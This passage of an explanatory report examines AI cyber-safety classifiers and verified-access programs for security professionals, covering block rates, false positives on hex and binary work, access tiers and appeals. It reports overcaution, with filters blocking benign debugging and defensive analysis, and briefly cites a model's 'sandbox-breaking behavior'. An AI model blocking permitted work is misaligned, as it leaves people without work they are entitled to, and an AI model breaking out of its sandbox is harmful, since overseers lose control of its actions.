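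Anthropic also tested the classifiers on a sample of security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, using only sessions that a language model had identified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. The sample probably makes all the models look more accurate than they are in practice, because it leaves out harmless sessions with an ambiguous purpose, where a classifier is most likely to go wrong.

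Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-code files that a compiler produces from source code. Anthropic reasons that attackers often don't have a program's source code, whereas defenders usually do. It concedes that some people have innocent reasons to look for flaws in a binary. The owner of an old router, for example, may have only the firmware file.

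This is the clearest link Anthropic has stated between low-level material and its hacking filter. A request to find the flaws in a program is allowed if the user supplies source code but blocked if they supply machine code. People and coding agents often read machine code as a hex dump, so a classifier could learn to treat hex as a sign of a binary. Anthropic doesn't say that its classifier does this, and its tests compare source code with binaries, not hex with other notation.

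Harmless work on a binary can begin like a search for vulnerabilities, as with the Codex sessions on the weather station's files and the web server. A classifier that can't yet tell the two apart may block both, particularly if it is set with a wide safety margin.

### Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing across Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and the office agent Cowork, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes the public version as the same model as Mythos with strong safeguards in these two areas.

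These percentages give a rough idea of how many of Fable 5.1's blocks came from the cyber classifier. If nearly all blocks fell into the two areas, and c is the share that concerned cybersecurity, then:

0.60c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.55

This gives c = 0.75, so about three in four blocks on Fable 5.1 would have been for cybersecurity. After the reductions, the share on Fable 5.2 would have been about two in three (30 out of every 45). The published percentages are rounded, so the true shares could differ noticeably, but the cyber classifier seems to have become the main source of interruptions after Anthropic narrowed the biology one.

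Two successive cuts of 60% would leave 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the cyber blocks on Fable 5. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure is an average per session in Claude Code and the second covers three products.

Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, the company must have achieved the reduction by making the classifier better at separating harmful from harmless requests, as it did for biology, because simply raising the threshold would have let more attacks through. The announced figures again count all blocks, not only mistaken ones, and don't distinguish work on binaries from other programming, so a developer who reads firmware in hex may have seen blocks fall by much less than 60%.

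When Fable 5.2 does block a cyber request, Opus 4.8 still answers it, as in June.

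## Verified access for security professionals

AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter, describes one approval from May 2026. Its writer asked Claude Code to explain how a new worm stole login tokens. The worm had spread in a hijacked version of a password manager's command-line tool, and it looked for tokens from several programs, including Claude Code. Anthropic's filter blocked the question and linked to the company's Cyber Verification Program. The writer applied at noon, citing published articles about the worm, and was approved at 3:27 p.m. Claude then fully answered essentially the same question. The retry may have succeeded by luck, but Anthropic designed the program to unblock such questions for approved users.

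A request to explain how a worm steals tokens reads the same whether the person wants to detect the worm or copy it. In a statement quoted by TechRound, OpenAI similarly says that the risk depends partly on who the user is and what reasons there are to trust them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company as moving from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

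An example with invented numbers shows how identity can decide a case that the text leaves open. Suppose a missed attack does 100 times as much damage as a wrongful block, and p is the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking then does less damage than answering when:

100 × p > 1 − p

This is true when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. If attackers send 5% of anonymous requests for an exploit but only 0.05% of requests from verified testers, the service should block the anonymous users and help the testers, even if both groups use the same words. A claim typed into the prompt is much weaker evidence than verification because anyone can type it, and in the student competition, prompts with such claims were refused more often.

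OpenAI has published an example of how trusted access changes GPT-5.5's response to a request for an exploit for CVE-2025-55182, a publicly catalogued flaw. By default, the model declined and offered defensive tools such as a version scanner. With trusted access, OpenAI shows it writing a vulnerable demonstration server, a working exploit and advice on how to fix the flaw.

### Anthropic's three tiers

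Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two programs. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, while the original Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic merged them on 6 October, as it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The new program has three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

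Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected flaws are real. Security teams can apply, and so can individuals on a paid plan, such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters (people who look for flaws in return for rewards).

Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, and each application can cover up to 75 users. A testing firm must provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers certified in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

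Specialized Access is for teams with permission to test systems such as power grids and flight software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic vets the tier's members together with the US government, and that existing Glasswing members will move into it.

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, mass destruction of data, or physical damage. Anthropic also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent.

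Anthropic also sets rules for account security, probably because anyone who steals a verified account gets its weaker safeguards. Even Defense Access requires multi-factor login, and organizations must replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

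Legitimate security work doesn't guarantee an organization access. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organization to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The merger seems to have narrowed what individuals can newly apply for. In a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one organization that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) describes applying for the same package from a private account. Penetration testing now falls under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals, although they can get Mythos through Defense Access.

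### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. OpenAI divided the program into two tiers in August, according to *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and testing patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and gives organizations access to specialized models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires additional approval.

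Approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organization has Red. Individuals generally can't get Red, so they face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest models even after verification.

An approved user may also see no change at first, because OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. In a company, an administrator has to enable it for specific people or projects, and a user of the Codex app then has to switch it on before sending a request. Approved users may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI still prohibits stealing data, creating malware and destructive testing.

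| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense | Blue |
| Identity check for individuals | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity verification, minimum age 18 |
| Login security for individuals | Multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from 15 December | Advanced Account Security with a physical security key |
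| Reduced safeguards on the newest models in the lowest tier | Yes | No |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed under ordinary approval |
| Target waiting time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team | None given |
| After a failed application | Reapply after seven days | Try again only if the system offers it |

### Tests, waiting times and failed checks

Anthropic has published one test of its access tiers, which Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The test used CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack tasks. The filters always blocked the public model on the first prompt. They blocked 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 trials, the same success rate as without safeguards.

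The tiers therefore differ in roughly the way Anthropic intends. Red Team members had no blocks in 50 trials, but their true block rate on such tasks could be as high as about 6%. The test also provides little evidence about false positives in Defense Access, because the tasks were attacks that this tier isn't supposed to allow. A fairer test for defenders would measure how often the filters interrupt malware analysis, which commonly involves reading hex.

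Neither company appears to have published how many applications it rejects. Anthropic says that Red Team reviews currently take longer than its two-week target because of high demand. AppSec Santa waited three and a half hours, but applied before the current tiers existed and could point to public work.

OpenAI has rejected some applicants who couldn't find out why. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but repeatedly being told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. Anthropic had accepted the researcher immediately. A colleague on the same team passed OpenAI's process after several attempts on different devices, which makes a technical fault plausible. OpenAI staff replied that they could neither explain nor override the result,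 and that the program allowed no retries or appeals.

The current rules allow another attempt if the system offers one, but Support still can't change the decision. OpenAI also admits to a separate technical error in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologized but didn't promise to restore their access.

Even approved users may have requests blocked. Anthropic warns that, while it refines its safeguards, they may experience both model refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red, for instance when a request seems too ambiguous to answer safely. An approved user may still receive the "cyber_policy" error or an answer from a fallback model.

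### Who gets left out

Verification lets a company keep its public filter strict without shutting out every professional. Anthropic says its public models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work", while it continues to reduce false positives for secure coding. A separate route for professionals could weaken the incentive to improve the public filter, because the people best able to recognize and document its mistakes would no longer encounter them. So far this doesn't seem to have happened at Anthropic, which announced two large reductions in cyber blocks on its public Fable models between September and November.

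The checks are hardest to pass for people with few credentials. A student in a cyber-defence competition may have no employer, certificate or published research. Claims Journal reports that Anthropic expects researchers to have a record of reported vulnerabilities, which someone who takes apart their own television for fun may also lack. Students under 18 can't join Daybreak, and both programs require individuals to have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires them to have a physical security key, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

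Small firms face similar problems when they compete with larger ones. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) warns that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A firm that can't pass the checks may lose customers to one that can, even if its staff are equally skilled.

The companies have responded partly with funding. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. These offers help organizations that can't afford access, but they do less for a hobbyist who can't prove eligibility.

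Anthropic has also built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Defenders can get some of the model's benefit from a tool like this without being able to direct the model freely. Claude Security is currently available to Enterprise customers, which limits how much it helps students and hobbyists.

Verification helps ordinary programmers even less. Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require the program, and advises organizations to give access only to people who do security work or closely related work. Someone who wants to know why a temperature sensor returns the wrong bytes has no security work to describe in an application. If a filter mistakes their hex dump for part of an exploit, the program offers no way around it, although the program is based on the assumption that such mistakes shouldn't happen.

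Anthropic's safeguards interrupted Van de Meer several times while he was tracking down a bug in FreeBSD, an operating system, although Anthropic considers debugging benign. He could apply for verified access because he also finds and reports security flaws. Another programmer chasing the same bug might have had no grounds to apply.

Verifying security professionals can't replace making a cyber filter more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a filter produces 10,000 false positives a month, 4,000 of them on requests from security professionals. If half of those 4,000 requests come from verified users, and verification removes all their false positives, the total falls by 2,000, or 20%. The other 8,000 remain, including 6,000 on requests from people who aren't security professionals.

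The program also changes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Verification as a security professional wouldn't help if a commit hash triggered a filter for content about weapons of mass destruction, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Notices, feedback and appeals

For people outside these programs, the main remedies are a fallback model, a notice and a way to complain. In Claude Code, van de Meer received a notice that Opus 5.5's safeguards had flagged the session, that Opus 4.8 was answering instead, and that he could edit his message and try again. The notice gave the category as "cyber" and acknowledged that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. He could also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation would pause after a block.

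This is more useful than a bare error because it identifies the kind of classifier involved, though not the passage that triggered the block. More detail would help harmless users fix the problem, but it would also help attackers learn which wording to avoid.

The notice lists the command "/feedback", one of several ways Anthropic lets users report mistakes. These reports can help Anthropic retrain a classifier, but they don't necessarily help the user finish the job. OpenAI lets API customers appeal if they lose access over suspicious activity, and tells them to contact Support if they need it back before a seven-day period ends.

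Approved Daybreak users can report an unexpected block to Support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. OpenAI asks them not to include passwords, private keys or confidential data from third parties. This takes some care with a hex dump, because a key stored in firmware looks much like the bytes around it.
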